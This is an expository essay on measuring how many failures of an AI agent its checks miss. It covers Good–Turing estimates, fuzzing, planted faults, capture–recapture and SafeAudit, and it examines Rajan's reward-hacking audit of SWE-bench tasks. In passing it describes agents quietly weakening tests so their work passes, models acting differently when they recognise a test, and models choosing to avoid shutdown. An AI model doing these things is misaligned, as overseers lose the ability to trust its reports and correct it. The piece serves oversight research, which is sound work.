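Chao1 is exact, apart from chance, if all the rare kinds are equally likely. Let λ be the average number of times each would appear in a sample of this size. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number seen zero times is f₁²/(2f₂). In the example λ is 1, so there are 12 unseen kinds that each occur about once in 10,000 sessions. Together they account for 0.12 percent of sessions, which agrees with Good–Turing. If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, Chao1 is too low, so statisticians treat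 it as a lower bound on the total.

### Covering sessions and covering kinds

The sample coverage of 99.88 percent weights each kind by how often it occurs, while the 77 percent figure counts each kind once. A kind that occurs in one session in 10,000 hardly affects sample coverage, but it makes up 1/52 of the list.

Sample coverage also looks high because most sessions contain no failure. If 300 of the 10,000 sessions failed, the 12 failures whose kind appeared only once make up 4 percent of all failures. About one future failure in 25 will therefore be of a new kind, even though only about one session in 800 will contain such a failure.

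The number of deployed sessions matters too. If customers run the agent a million times a month, a discovery probability of 0.12 percent means about 1,200 sessions a month with a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. That may be acceptable if the failures are badly formatted reports. But if one of the 12 missing kinds is wiping a customer's data, a rate of once in 10,000 sessions means it will happen about 100 times a month.

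When rare failures can be severe, the share of kinds seen is the more relevant figure, because any unseen kind could be severe. It is also the less reliable one. Suppose there are another 600 kinds, each occurring once in ten million sessions. They would add only 0.006 percentage points to the discovery probability, and the overseer would more likely than not have seen none of them in 10,000 sessions. She would then have seen 40 of 652 kinds, or 6 percent. Because her data could look the same with or without these extra kinds, the 77 percent is best read as "at most about 77 percent". Neither figure includes severity, so she still has to judge how bad the unseen kinds could be.

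A single example of a kind of failure may also not be enough to test a check against that kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter version of Good–Turing for machine-learning systems that accounts for whether each state has appeared often enough in the data to support reliable performance.

### How precise the estimate is, and when to stop

Twelve is a small number to base an estimate on. A common approximation puts the standard error of U at √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, here about 0.05 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.02 to 0.22 percent. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing for facts that appear once in training data, quotes such a guarantee from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. For 10,000 sessions, it allows an error of about five percentage points at 95 percent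 confidence, which is about forty times the estimate.

The overseer also has to decide when to stop testing. If she recalculates U every hundred sessions and stops as soon as it falls below her limit, she will tend to stop when U is low by chance, so the usual confidence interval no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

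In their method, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that new kinds of failure still have a probability of at least u. He starts with one unit of money, gains a little after every session that shows nothing new, and loses some after every session that does. If the claim is true, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. Once he reaches 20, the developer can rule out that value of u. The bound is the largest u that she cannot yet rule out. In SWE-Chat, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks, and tighter even than an uncorrected one.

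Li and colleagues also let the developer define "unseen". They suggest, as one option, calling a failure unseen if the existing mitigations would not address it. The quantity they bound is then close to the gap, provided that whoever decides what counts as a failure does not rely on the same checks. Under the ordinary definition, the two can differ widely, because an existing check may well catch a new kind of failure, while a familiar kind may regularly get past every check.

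### How the estimates have done in fuzzing

Böhme illustrates STADS with a week-long AFL run on an image library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths with 63.6 million inputs, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The discovery probability was about seven in a million, and Chao1 put path coverage at 77.6 percent. Twelve hours later the figures were eight in ten million and 97.9 percent. The time since the last new path, which AFL displays, would have been a poor guide, because it was 18 minutes at the first reading and only 31 seconds at the second. But Chao1 overestimated the total at 12 hours. Its coverage figure implies about 6,370 paths, whereas after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408.

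The main evaluation covered six widely used programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each, or 8.2 months of fuzzing in all. Nobody knows the true totals, so the evaluation used each run's own estimate at 100 hours instead. Chao1 came within 10 percent of that final estimate in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. Measured this way, the errors had to shrink towards zero by the end of each run, whether or not the final estimate was right.

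There was reason to doubt the estimate of path coverage for OpenSSL, an encryption library. It fell from 93.3 percent at 48 hours to 88.6 percent at 100 hours, even though AFL kept finding new paths. In libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths seemed to level off and then jumped, in one run by about a quarter after 65 hours. The discovery probability was steadier, varying little between runs on the same program, although it differed between programs by up to four orders of magnitude.

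These formulas assume that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same throughout the sample. AFL breaks this assumption by design, because it builds new inputs from those that reached new code. The resulting error is called adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run, so a tester who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper proposes estimators to correct for this.

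Estimating the total reachable code has proved harder still. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which used more than a century of processor time. Coverage plotted against the logarithm of time showed any sign of levelling off for only one program. They then tested seven estimators, some related to Chao1. On five tiny programs whose reachable code they could establish, all but one of the estimators were within 15 percent of the true total on average after an initial period. On six real programs, most estimates were "false peaks", totals that the fuzzer later passed. After a day on the video library FFmpeg, AFL++ had covered 15,296 blocks of code, and the highest of the seven estimates was 17,237. After a week, AFL++ had covered 22,555. For a small image converter, all seven estimators indicated after a day that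 the 486 blocks already covered were all that the fuzzer could reach, but it covered 20 more by the end of the week.

Adaptive bias cannot be the whole explanation. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated a fuzzer that could not adapt, by sampling from fixed frequencies taken from the real runs. The estimates still carried almost no information about the total until the simulation had run about a tenth of the inputs needed to reach it. Inputs reach most blocks of code very rarely, and a sample gives little information about kinds far rarer than those it contains. An overseer with only 10,000 sessions should expect the same problem, so her figure of 52 kinds is less reliable than her 0.12 percent.

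### Who decides what counts as one kind

A fuzzer assigns each input to a path automatically. For an agent's failures, a person or a language model has to decide whether two of them are the same. Suppose that five of the overseer's 12 one-off failures were edits that made a failing test pass, each in a different testing tool. She could count them as five kinds or as one. With 300 failed sessions, her choices range widely:

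| How she sorts the 300 failures | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated total kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as one kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| The five test edits as one kind | 36 | 7 | 6 | 0.07% | 40 |
| The original 40 kinds | 40 | 12 | 6 | 0.12% | 52 |
| Every failure as its own kind | 300 | 300 | 0 | 3% | 45,150 |

(When no kind has appeared exactly twice, Chao1 uses f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 in place of the fraction.)

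The discovery probability can be anything from zero to the failure rate, here 3 percent, depending on how finely she sorts the failures into kinds. The estimated total number of kinds has no such upper limit. She should therefore choose a definition of "kind" that suits how she plans to use the result. For planning repairs, the five test edits are one kind if one repair would fix them all. She also has to settle the rule before looking at the counts, because merging a few one-off cases afterwards makes the agent look better tested.

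### Sessions that resemble deployment

Li and colleagues assume in their basic setting that each test is an independent draw from the tasks the agent will meet in deployment. Böhme states a corresponding limit for fuzzing, where his estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If the overseer's team writes the test tasks, the 0.12 percent is the chance of a surprise on another task that the team might write, and customers may ask for quite different things.

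Sessions that depend on one another cause a less obvious error. If one customer's faulty set-up produces the same unusual failure in 20 sessions, that failure no longer counts as rare, even though only one customer in the sample had it. Such clusters reduce f₁ and make the estimate too low. Counting customers instead of sessions would avoid this, but the sample would be much smaller.

Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in deployment. An overseer who has tested too many easy tasks could, for example, give the difficult ones more weight. Reweighting doesn't help with a type of task that is missing from the tests, because there are no results to weight.

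### An agent that changes

A session can leave something behind that affects the next one, such as a changed file or a note in the agent's memory. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends restoring exactly the same state, including the operating system, before every test, which virtual machines make possible. An overseer can do this for an agent in a closed environment, but she can't reset an outside service that the agent has written to.

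Training makes rewarded exploits more common, so a failure too rare to appear in the first 10,000 sessions may be common in the next 10,000. An estimate based on the first sessions would then be too low, as with adaptive bias in fuzzing. A repair also changes the frequencies, so counts from before the repair don't describe the repaired agent.

The estimate also fails if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. More test sessions would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Sampling real deployment traffic helps, as long as the agent cannot tell which sessions someone will review.

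### What no check can see

The estimates cover only failures that someone notices. Böhme points out the same limit for fuzzing, where a guarantee covers only flaws that the tools can detect.

This is the most serious limitation for the overseer. Suppose that in 200 of her 10,000 sessions the agent quietly weakened a test and the reviewers thought the work was fine. Those sessions count as successes, so they affect neither f₁ nor f₂, and the discovery probability is still 0.12 percent, even though the agent's actual rate of undetected failures is at least 2 percent. A million more sessions would not correct the 0.12 percent figure, because the reviewers would pass the new cases too.

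She could count kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure. In fuzzing, this gives a useful upper bound on the probability of a crash. If no input has crashed the program, a crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so its probability can't exceed the discovery probability for new behaviour, apart from the error in estimating it. But this assumes that somebody would have recognised a crash. If reviewers have already filed a weakened test under "routine edit", it belongs to a known kind of behaviour, and the bound doesn't include it.

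### When no failure has appeared

If the overseer is looking for one particular failure and sees none, f₁ is zero and Good–Turing gives a probability of zero. A simple calculation gives a more sensible answer. If the failure has probability p in each session, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If n sessions pass without a failure, the failure rate is no more than about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 clean sessions the limit is 0.03 percent, which still allows 300 failures in a million sessions. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million sessions would require about three million clean ones.

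The 3/n limit applies only if she names the failure before she looks at the sessions. In the earlier example, she can't lump together everything outside her 40 kinds, observe that none of it occurred in 10,000 sessions, and conclude that its total probability is below 0.03 percent, because she defined the group as whatever had not occurred. Good–Turing accounts for this, and its estimate for the same failures is four times as high. The 3/n limit also depends on the other assumptions, including that the sessions are independent and that the reviewer would have noticed the failure.

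### Forecasting from near misses

Most teams can't test three million sessions. A session without a failure doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that closeness to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

They measure what they call the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that the model's answer shows some chosen behaviour. A harmful request that the model refuses might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They find this probability by sampling many answers or, for a specific text, by calculating it directly from the model. They then look only at the queries with the highest probabilities and extend the trend among them. With p for the elicitation probability, each query gets a score

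ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that at the high end the scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the top 1 percent of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent at least one in 10,000. The quantity −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A test with 1,000 queries would probably not have shown any failures.

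Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest among 90,000. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

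Jones and colleagues also studied misaligned choices, such as avoiding being switched off. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions under them. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the two methods' errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. Jones and colleagues also note that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

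All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

### Later tests of the forecasts

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied extreme-value forecasting to 7,725 harmful queries. Estimates from a random 30 percent of the queries reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and nearly every query had paraphrases in both sets, since the 7,725 consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals.

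Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results with real user prompts. For prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 other prompts.

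Schwarzer and Niekum name two conditions for an accurate forecast. The straight line has to continue as far as the deployment size, and the test has to include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. They conclude that no forecasting method can solve this problem if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They instead train the model so that its highest scores follow the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

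Other methods for estimating rare outputs also have errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that some estimates fall to zero, while a method that avoids zeros tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

The method is also harder to apply to agents, because an agent's session may take hours, while a single answer from a language model can be sampled repeatedly in much less time. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 sessions, ten times the overseer's whole sample, and would still give little information about tasks on which the agent fails less than once in 100 attempts. She would also have to name the behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. So she could forecast how often the agent will delete a folder it was told to keep, but not estimate how many other kinds of failure are missing from her list.

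## Testing checks with planted faults and independently generated cases

Good–Turing and related estimators count only the failures that a reviewer noticed. An overseer can avoid this limit by creating failures herself. She then knows which runs are bad without relying on her checks or reviewers, and can calculate the share of these failures that the checks caught. That share is exact for the failures she created, but how far it applies to the agent's own failures depends on how she created hers.

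### Planting faults in good work

Software testers have used mutation testing since the 1970s. A tool plants small errors in a working program, as in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of code coverage, and the mutation score is the share of those errors that make a test fail.

The overseer can plant faults in her agent's logs instead. She takes records of good runs, adds a fault to each, and runs her checks on them. For example, she might delete the approval step before a large transfer. Suppose the checks catch 80 of 100 planted faults. If they catch real harmful actions at the same rate, the 60 they caught last month were 80 percent of the total, so she estimates that there were 75 and that the checks missed 15. In the earlier example there were 100, so the checks missed 40. Her estimate is too low because the planted faults were easier to catch than the real harmful actions.

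Mutation testing relies on the assumption that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so that real faults are small like the planted ones. It also relies on the assumption that tests that catch small faults will catch most of the larger faults made up of them. These assumptions fit programmers better than they fit an agent in training. Training selects for exploits that get past the checks, because only those earn reward, while the planted faults were not selected this way. The agent's surviving failures are therefore likely to be harder to catch than faults planted at random.

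Planted faults can also be too hard. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested whether 14 language models could repair 15 real software vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones. Several models usually repaired the same real vulnerabilities, but they mostly failed on the artificial ones. Repairing a flaw differs from detecting it, and the models may have seen the published fixes for the real flaws in training. Still, the overseer can't assume that her planted faults are as difficult as real ones, or know in advance whether they are easier or harder.

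A planted change may break no rule, or more than one. If a transfer never needed approval, deleting the approval step does no harm, and a check is right to pass the run. Testers call such changes equivalent mutants. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted defects in valid agent trajectories and had two language models look for them. Its original answer key listed one defect where the change had broken two rules, so a model that reported the other violation lost marks for a correct finding. Under the corrected key, when a trajectory contained two defects, the models reported exactly one of them in 62 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and task type, and both in at most 33 percent. Tests with only one planted fault per run would not have shown this.

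Planted faults can reveal weaknesses that attackers overlook. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested the verifiers of a scientific computing benchmark this way. He spoiled the correct output for each of 40 tasks in known ways, such as rescaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, to produce 780 wrong outputs. The verifiers for 35 tasks rejected everything clearly wrong. Four others accepted numbers that were off by more than the task allowed, and one checked little more than the size of each table. Language models that he had set to attack the benchmark had not broken any of these five. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, while planted faults reveal tolerances that are too wide and parts of the output that the verifier never reads.

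### Two teams and the exploits they share

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), a paper on predicting software flaws, mentions planting flaws as a way to measure how well testers search. It also describes a method that uses real flaws. One team looks for flaws and leaves them unfixed, then a second team searches the same program without knowing what the first found. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by catching, tagging and releasing animals, then trying to catch them again.

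Suppose the overseer has two teams look for exploits in her checks. Team A finds 30, team B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 12 of B's 20, or 60 percent. If B's list is a fair sample of all the exploits there are, A found 60 percent of those too, and the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together, the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different exploits, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither team found. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimated total of 50 a standard error of about six.

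The method depends on matching the two lists correctly. If a stricter reader decided that four of the 12 shared finds were different exploits, the estimate would rise from 50 to 75. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this problem as one of two reasons capture–recapture fails for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. The other is that the two captures must be independent.

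Independence is the harder condition. Let a be team A's chance of finding a particular exploit and b be team B's chance. These differ from one exploit to the next. On average, the formula gives roughly

estimated total ≈ true total × (mean of a × mean of b) / (mean of a × b)

When the same exploits are easy for both teams, the mean of the product is larger than the product of the means, and the estimate is too low. For example, there might be 150 exploits, 100 of which neither team can find. If A finds 60 percent of the other 50 and B finds 40 percent, then on average A would report 30 and B would report 20, with 12 in common, as before. The formula would still give 50.

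More teams help, but no number of them can reveal an exploit that all of them are bound to miss. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for differences in bug difficulty and tester skill. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable estimates.

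### Teams that use the same models

Two teams that both search with language models are likely to find the same things. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. They had ten language models search the code as it stood before the fixes. The best run found 20.8 percent of the bugs. A panel of models confirmed as real 84 percent of the findings that matched no fix, and a person who graded a sample mostly agreed. The models found a different mix of bugs, with wrong arithmetic and comparisons making up 19 percent of their findings but 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Even within a given type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the fixes.

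The estimate depends on which teams are compared. At medium effort, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,774 findings on average, and 7 percent matched a fix. With the maintainers as team A and the model as team B, the formula gives about 35,000 bugs. If two runs of the model share six times as many findings as that pair do, it gives about 6,000. The larger figure may well be too high, because some findings are false and teams with different specialities share fewer finds than independent teams would. The smaller figure, which an overseer would get by running the same model twice, may well be too low.

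Linux developers have noticed the overlap too. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026) wrote that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and now receives five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that different people now report the same bug daily, which had never happened before. GamingOnLinux (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Some of this duplication would occur even if people searched independently, because duplicates increase faster than reports. Still, it shows how quickly similar tools can make a long list of reports look complete.

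Switching to another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or underlying architecture, but also for more accurate models, so the best available models may be the least independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

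The small study *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports evidence against shared blind spots among models, at least for the one short specification it tested. Models from four companies each searched the specification three times for five planted defects. OpenAI's and Google's models found all five every time. Anthropic's missed one defect in one run, and xAI's missed a different one in every run. But the test was easy, since every model found at least four of the five defects in each run. It also could have revealed a kind of defect that all four models overlook only if someone had thought to plant it.

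If an overseer's two teams both rely on language models, she should therefore treat the 12 missed exploits as a minimum. Human testers make a better second team than another model, if she can afford them.

### SafeAudit and the uncovered rate

*Who Tests the Testers?* describes SafeAudit, a system that a team at Purdue University used to measure how much a safety benchmark leaves out. SafeAudit has a language model invent new unsafe situations, then counts how many of them the benchmark's lessons fail to prevent.

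The generator starts from the agent's tools. It lists workflows (sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger) and identifies where each could go wrong. For example, a user asks an email agent to forward a financial report to the head of billing. The agent searches the contacts, finds two matches, one of them an outside contractor, and sends the report to whichever is listed first. In the main experiment, the generator produces 25 such patterns for each environment (a set of tools such as email or online shopping). It then turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases by varying the user's job, the business context and how much the user leaves the agent to decide, for a total of 500 cases per environment.

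For each unsafe case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent that failure. A program picks the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the rule that makes the most of the remaining cases safe, and so on until no unsafe cases are left. People then remove duplicates, leaving between 7 and 20 rules per environment.

SafeAudit now runs the agent on the 500 generated cases with the first rule added to its instructions. A judge model labels each trajectory safe or unsafe, and SafeAudit removes the safe cases. It then runs the agent on the remaining cases with the next rule, and repeats this for each rule on the list.

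uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / all generated cases

The procedure also treats two failures as the same kind if one rule prevents both.

The Purdue team applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks (Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety), with four environments from each. They compared it with two simpler generators, which also produced 500 cases per environment. One asked a model directly for ways the agent could fail, and the other, SIRAJ, worked from a fixed list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent. Its own rates varied enormously:

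| Agent's model | Lowest of 12 environments | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.8% | 45.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.6% | 29.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% | 19.0% | 34.6% |

The paper's main claim, that existing benchmarks leave more than 20 percent of unsafe patterns uncovered, holds on average. But the uncovered share is below 20 percent in 17 of the 36 combinations, including all 12 for AgentHarm.

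All three models are small and date from 2024. The team later tested five other models in five environments of Agent-SafetyBench. GPT-5 had the lowest uncovered rates, from 6.6 percent in banking to 13.4 percent in health. GPT-4o-mini's rates in those environments ranged from 37.8 to 69.6 percent.

### What the uncovered rate depends on

The benchmark was the same for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the difference between them can't be a difference in what the benchmark covers. The denominator contains all generated cases, including those the agent would have handled safely without any rules. The rate is therefore roughly a product:

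uncovered rate = (unsafe without rules / generated) × (still unsafe with rules / unsafe without rules)

Only the second factor concerns the benchmark. Suppose one agent is unsafe in 400 of 500 cases and another in 80, and the rules fix half of each agent's unsafe cases. The uncovered rates are 40 and 8 percent, although the rules were equally effective for both. The paper attributes GPT-5's low rates to its stronger safety training and its ability to apply a rule to new situations, which would lower both factors.

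An agent can also score well because it is less capable. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average in the table, but with the rules in place it completed only 52 to 64 percent of a set of harmless tasks, compared with 80 to 88 percent for GPT-4o-mini. An agent that fails partway through a workflow may never reach the step where it would have done harm.

The generator is instructed to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that simple rules would block, so its cases are not a sample of what users ask for, or even of what it would write without those instructions. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it raises the uncovered rate. The 56 percent rate for email, for example, is the share of cases on which the rules failed in a set chosen partly because rules were likely to fail on them. The instruction also makes the comparison between generators less informative, because the prompt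 for direct generation does not include it.

Other features of the procedure also lower the uncovered rate. In the published pseudocode, the agent gets one rule at a time, and a case drops out the first time the judge calls a trajectory safe. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, each rule gives it another chance to pass by luck. If it fails a case nine times out of ten regardless of the rule, that case has only a 28 percent chance of remaining uncovered after 12 rules. When the team shuffled the rules, the uncovered rate had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 percentage points. The order shouldn't matter much if each rule acts alone, so luck probably explains some of this variation.

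The judge model also affects the result. It was 91.5 percent accurate in earlier tests, so its error rate was about the same as GPT-5's reported unsafe rate. A case counts as uncovered only if the judge calls it unsafe after every rule, which removes some false alarms but not those that recur. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the uncovered rate for email fell from 56.4 to 45.8 percent, and the rate for banking rose from 37.8 to 43.6 percent. SafeAudit beat direct generation under both judges, so its ranking against other generators is more reliable than any of its percentages.

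The remaining unsafe cases are useful whatever the percentage means. A language model sorted failures by what went wrong, at what stage, and what kind of detail was involved. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases matched nothing in the benchmark under this sorting. An overseer can read the unmatched cases and add the missing tests.

### A curve that levels off

The team also present completeness as a curve. For two environments, they generated 1,000 cases and calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10, the first 20 and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off, at a different height in each environment. They interpret this as the generator gradually covering more of the unsafe interactions, with each further case adding less.

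The curve is weak evidence about how many kinds of failure the rules miss, because the uncovered rate only measures the share of cases they miss. If the cases came in random order, that share would on average be the same for 10 cases as for 100. A rise means that the rules missed later cases more often than early ones, and with only 10 cases, one case moves the rate by ten points. When the rate levels off, the generator may still be producing new kinds of failure at the same pace.

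Counting kinds would give a better curve, but it too could level off because the generator couldn't produce any more kinds, even if more existed. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) could measure such a limit because the total was known. It gave ten small, cheap language models the files that contained 95 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. All ten models together found 84 when each also had a short briefing on the code. None found the remaining 11, nine of which were in C programs. An overseer with only the best model would have had no sign of the other 30. Because an AI system had discovered all 95, even this total leaves out flaws that only people or other tools can find.

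### Checking exploits against the correct fix

SafeAudit relies on a judge model because an open-ended task has no answer key. Many coding tasks do have one, including the 49 in Rajan's main audit. These tasks are from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software. Each task comes with tests that decide whether an agent's patch (its change to the code) counts as a fix, and with the gold patch, which is the fix that the project's developers adopted. If the tests accept a wrong patch, an agent that trains on the task can earn reward without fixing the bug. Rajan calls such a task hackable and reports the share of tasks that are.

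To find hackable tasks, he gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch for each task, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches he ran, 25 passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, therefore reported that 28.6 percent of the tasks were hackable.

In a later version, Rajan checked whether the 25 patches were wrong. He first compared the text of each with the gold patch, ignoring spacing and comments, and found that five were the same. For the other 20, a language model wrote small programs that ran the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the gold patch. Two more patches behaved the same as the gold patch, so the attacker had supplied a correct patch in seven cases where Rajan had asked for a wrong one. Three of the 14 tasks had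 no wrong patch left, which reduced the figure to 11 of 49, or 22.4 percent.

The inflation is worse when the attacker isn't shown the gold patch, because it can't deliberately avoid that patch and the shortest patch that passes is often the real fix. Rajan repeated the attack with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt and three times without it. In the runs without the excerpt, 31 percent of the passing patches were the gold patch.

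| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Patch behaves differently from the gold patch | Difference shows on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be a legitimate fix, so the last column uses a stricter standard. The tests look weak for 8 to 58 percent of the same 49 tasks, depending on the attacker and on what counts as a wrong patch. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and that auditors should name the attacker whenever they report a rate.

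Repeating the attack did not remove this dependence. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in its three runs. Together, the runs found 35 different tasks, 29 of them at least twice. These counts imply that two runs shared 23.7 tasks on average, so capture–recapture with two runs would typically estimate a total of about 34, fewer than the 35 found in three runs.

Correct fixes can also show how far to trust a judge model. In another part of the audit, a judge decided whether newly written tests would block known exploits. Rajan then ran the tests, which settled 61 of the judge's approvals, and 30 of those were wrong. SafeAudit's judge has a different task, labelling trajectories safe or unsafe, and may well do better, but there is no comparable check on SafeAudit's uncovered rate.

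These attack rates measure what the tests would accept from someone trying to fool them. Rajan also looked at what the tests had accepted in practice, using successful runs from the training data of an open coding agent. In 19.4 percent of the 873 runs whose patches were not copies of the correct fix, the patch gave a different result on a case that the task description mentions. A model reviewer considered most of those differences harmless, such as a change in output order, and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. With a second reviewer, the figure was 6.4 percent if both had to agree and 10.5 percent if either was enough. No person checked these verdicts.

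## How a new check can move failures instead of removing them

Planted faults, rival teams and attackers each give the overseer a list of things her checks missed. She can write a check for everything on the list, but an agent that trains against the new checks may start to fail in other ways.

### Closing, shifting and the displacement ratio

Let π be the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation, and let K be the set of checks. G(π, K) is the gap per run for that policy and those checks. As a sum over all possible trajectories t,

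G(π, K) = Σ π(t) × miss(t, K)

where π(t) is the probability of the trajectory, and miss(t, K) is 1 if it contains a bad action that every check in K misses and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the overseer adds a check and calls the larger set K′. Whatever gets past K′ would also have got past K, so as long as the policy stays the same,

G(π, K′) ≤ G(π, K)

If she runs the new check on last month's logs, the number of misses can only fall or stay the same. But training then changes the policy from π to π′, and the total change in the gap has two parts:

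G(π′, K′) − G(π, K) = [G(π, K′) − G(π, K)] + [G(π′, K′) − G(π, K′)]

The bracket with the old policy in both terms is the direct effect of the check, which is zero or negative. The other bracket is the effect of adaptation, which can have either sign. If the total is negative, the check has closed at least part of the gap. If other undetected failures have replaced the blocked ones, the check has shifted the gap, and the total may be zero or positive.

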